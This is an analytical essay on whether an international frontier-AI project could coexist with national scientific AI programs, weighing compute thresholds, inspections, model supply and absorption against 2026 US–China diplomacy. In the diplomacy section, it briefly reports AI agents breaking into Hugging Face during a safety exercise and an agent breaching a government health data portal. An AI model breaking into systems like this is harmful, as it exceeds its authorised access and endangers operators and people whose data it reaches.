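China already releases ScienceOne with open weights, and the United States plans to do the same with Genesis-Science-1. Open weights allow sharing without negotiation, but the publisher doesn't give anyone else a vote and can stop publishing at any time. They may even weaken the case for pooling, because a laboratory that can download a good model has less reason to help pay for making one.

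The two cases cover different parts of scientific AI:

| Part of scientific AI | Likely outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons models and their data | National under any treaty | Secrecy laws |
| Health records and genomes | Data stay at home, though governments might share some models | Privacy and export rules |
| Models for drugs, batteries and chips | National, or shared among close allies | Profits from inventions |
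| Models for particle physics, astronomy and climate | Shared | Little commercial value, and data that scientists already exchange |
| General assistants for scientists | Shared through open weights | Rivals already have similar models |
| Frontier models behind laboratory agents | Disputed | Cost favors sharing, but the countries that lead want to keep their lead |

A joint frontier project would directly control only the last of these, unless its founders set a low compute threshold or chose to absorb the rest.

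### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI more seriously in 2026, but not about building it together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Such incidents had already shown the need for both. Nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

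Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way to report incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

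The White House dealt with American companies separately. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the Associated Press described as one to "self-police". Under its reported terms, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord assumes that private companies will keep building frontier models, which exclusivity would end.

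Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. Xi asked that the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump rejected global regulation of AI. On 20 November Trump nevertheless announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would be or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

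Bessent did describe one agreement from the meeting, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Before the trip, Bessent had said the dialogue should be used to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models and set up the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

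These would all be rules about using and testing AI. Two countries could follow all of them while each trained any model it liked, so the rules don't bring a joint project much closer. Shared testing methods might help a little, since members of a joint project would have to agree on when a model was safe to release.

Several decisions in November went against an international project. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Under Forethought's proposal, half of the joint project's computing power would be outside the United States, largely so that one country couldn't seize all of it, and the project would probably hire an American company to develop the models. Trump's rule would prohibit this arrangement. The Commerce Department's new restrictions also cover overseas data centers where Chinese organizations rent computing power. If the administration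 objects to Chinese researchers renting chips, it would surely object to a project that gave them frontier models. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The one clear step toward joint development was Europe's launch of EFAI on 2 December. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a coalition first and then bargain with the United States, which would take them more seriously if they could threaten to build their own AI. Two of EFAI's founders, Germany and the Netherlands, are also on Forethought's list of proposed founding members for the larger project. But EFAI is still far too small to worry the US government, and its founders haven't presented it as a bargaining tool.

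If a joint project did become possible, its founders would have to decide what to do about national programs. They could exempt small models, exempt programs that accept inspection, supply the laboratories with frontier models, or take over the laboratories' AI work.

### Exempting programs below a threshold

Most governments could easily accept this arrangement at a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would not affect their programs. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to give up or shrink some of the biology models they are proudest of. Under either limit, the United States would still have to place its frontier companies under international control.

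Nearly all the computing power and staff of the national programs would remain outside the project and could be a considerable reserve. Stevens thought FASST would need about 2,000 more people, and many of them would have learned to train large models. Researchers who disliked the strict security of an international project could also leave their companies for a national laboratory.

That reserve would make it easier to hide a frontier effort. The atomic consultants' plan would have made any large national plant illegal. Under a threshold rule, a laboratory could lawfully own 100,000 chips, employ experts and use huge amounts of electricity, so none of these would look suspicious.

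If Argonne diverted a tenth of its planned Solstice machine to a secret project for a year, that share would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the assumptions above for a 90-day run. That is more than ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. This would be legal under the higher limit but far exceed the lower one. The whole machine could also exceed the lower limit within hours, so inspectors would have to account for its work almost hour by hour. A threshold without inspection provides no way to do this.

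Discoveries would belong to whoever made them, as they do now. A Genesis team would keep its inventions, and a Chinese institute could choose whether to publish its model. Countries without their own programs would gain only what others chose to publish or sell.

### Exempting programs that accept inspection

Under this arrangement a government would declare its large computers, and inspectors would check that nobody was training a frontier model on them. National laboratories would keep as much computing power and staff as under a plain threshold, but outsiders would know where the computers and staff were and roughly what they were doing. Once a government had accounted for most of its chips, inspectors could also concentrate on the undeclared ones.

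Governments would be less willing to sign. They could probably open a fusion laboratory's computer to inspectors more easily than a weapons laboratory's. The founders could treat military machines differently according to size. Venado, at Los Alamos, is slow enough for inspectors to ignore at the higher limit. El Capitan, at Livermore, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years if it did nothing else, so other members would want some assurance about it. Measurements of its electricity use or network traffic might provide that without revealing any warhead data, although no nuclear power has yet accepted such measurements on a weapons computer.

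A drug company that trained a model with a Genesis team also wouldn't want foreign officials reading its data, which might be worth more than the model. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training data but not copy it, but companies may object even to that. If inspectors measured only how much computation a machine did and how its chips communicated, inventors could keep their secrets, but inspectors would find it harder to tell a large protein model from a small chatbot.

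The 2026 talks suggest that the United States and China are far from inspecting each other's computers, and they have not yet worked out how to report an accident. Allies could start sooner. Japan and the United States already plan to use each other's supercomputers, so each will learn something about the other's work through ordinary research. Inspections among allies alone, however, would not cover China, the country Washington worries about most.

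### Supplying frontier models to the laboratories

The joint project could also give national laboratories its frontier models, so they would not need to train their own. The offer would appeal more to Japan and most European countries, which already rent American models, than to the United States, which has several competing suppliers at home.

Forethought's draft treaty wouldn't give the laboratories much. Members would get votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but like non-members who obeyed the rules, they could only buy remote access to whichever models the project chose to open. That access could also be cut off. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers, as protection against an American takeover. If one leader could use a switch alone, which the draft leaves open, an unrelated dispute could stop experiments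 in every laboratory that relied on the project.

The project could solve that problem by giving laboratories copies of its models, but then it would lose control of those copies. Under the Forethought plan, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model's weights, and they would be very unlikely to agree to leave a working copy at a weapons laboratory.

The arrangement would work better for civilian science. Laboratories would keep their domain-specific models and data and connect both to the project's general model, as Genesis researchers do with commercial models. They could also use a method like Shanghai's Memory Decoder if they had deep enough access.

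With fewer reasons to train large models, governments would find it harder to justify large training teams, so less frontier expertise would stay outside the project. The remaining danger would be distillation, in which a government trains its own model on the supplied models' answers. A government could hide this by spreading its questions among hundreds of researchers. The project could watch for unusual patterns, as companies do, but these would be hard to spot among thousands of genuine scientific questions.

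Inventors would probably own the discoveries they made with the project's models. The draft treaty gives the project the intellectual property in its own work, including the models, but has no clause about users' discoveries. Companies such as OpenAI generally let customers own what they produce, and governments would be unlikely to accept less from a project they were funding.

The project would learn a lot about its members' research, though. A battery laboratory that sent unpublished measurements to a remote model would be showing them to an institution run partly by its competitors. Rules could forbid staff to look at the data, but Japanese manufacturers, who already worry about their data in a partnership with one ally, would want stronger protection.

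### Absorbing the laboratories' AI work

A joint project could instead take over the laboratories' scientific AI along with frontier development. Scientists wouldn't have to move, since the project could pay them where they worked, as RAISE pays researchers at their own universities. But the project would control their models, data and priorities.

Few governments would agree to put their scientific AI programs under international control. Secrecy and data laws would exclude weapons work and many medical records from the start, and officials would have to tell companies that an international body now controlled research the companies had helped pay for.

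This would improve security, but only partly. Governments would have little civilian justification for large AI clusters, so any they kept would stand out, as the atomic consultants had wanted. But the weapons laboratories would remain outside the project, with large computers, strict secrecy and skilled staff. They would be the obvious place to hide a frontier effort, and absorbing the fusion and climate teams would not prevent that. Scientists who had worked for the project would also go home knowing how to train large models. Hausenloy and colleagues would bind their consortium's staff with non-compete clauses, but the scientists would keep their knowledge, and a government that hired them would be very unlikely to enforce the clauses against itself.

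The biggest change from absorption would be in who profits from discoveries. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own its inventions and divide the profits by investment. If a new alloy earned the project $1 billion, the United States would receive $520 million, the other eight founders $150 million between them, later investors $230 million, and countries in good standing the remaining $100 million. If those eight founders had equal shares, Britain would receive about $19 million from a British discovery, whereas a British company that made the discovery itself might have earned most of the $1 billion. Selling the alloy's patent to a private company would require a two-thirds vote.

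Poorer countries would do better than they do now, because half of the $100 million would be split equally among countries and the other half by population. This is the best moral argument for absorption. It also gives the countries that make most of the discoveries a reason to refuse, unless they cared more about controlling frontier AI than about the profits from it.

### Does an exemption empty the monopoly?

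Supporters of a monopoly can object that any exemption defeats the monopoly's purpose. Almost any government could describe a general-purpose model as scientific. An exemption for science would have covered even the model Stevens wanted, which would talk to researchers and direct the laboratories' other models.

The objection holds for exemptions based on purpose. It is weaker against exemptions based on compute, because a compute limit also limits how capable an outside model can be. Suppose outside models could use up to 10²⁷ FLOP and the project used ten times as much. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year, outsiders who kept up with those algorithms would match the project's current model in a little over two years. If the project used only three times the outside limit, they would need about one year.

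Whether such a lead is enough depends on what the monopoly is for. Forethought wants it mainly to reduce racing and give the developer time, and thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. For that purpose, an exemption removes some of the monopoly's benefit but leaves most of it. Hausenloy and colleagues think models beyond a certain level are dangerous whoever is ahead, so on their view a two-year lead only delays the danger.

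National governments can reply that no major state would sign without an exemption, and that a monopoly nobody joins has no effect. The history of CERN and Intelsat partly supports this. The reply is convincing for weapons work, because without an exemption the United States, China and the other nuclear powers would have to open their most secret laboratories.

For civilian science, though, a government that cared enough about a treaty might accept a limit that ruled out one or two of its large protein models, particularly if the international project supplied something better. Forethought similarly argues that countries which believed AGI was close would behave very differently from today, because they would risk losing everything to whoever built it first. But MacAskill also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case they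 would have little reason to give up anything, and the exemption would make little difference.

The reply also doesn't justify every exemption a government might ask for. A state can keep its weapons data, patient records and domain-specific models without training a frontier model, so wanting to keep them is no reason to claim the right to train one. If the United States insisted on that right as well, the disagreement would be about control of frontier AI, and exempting more sciences wouldn't settle it.
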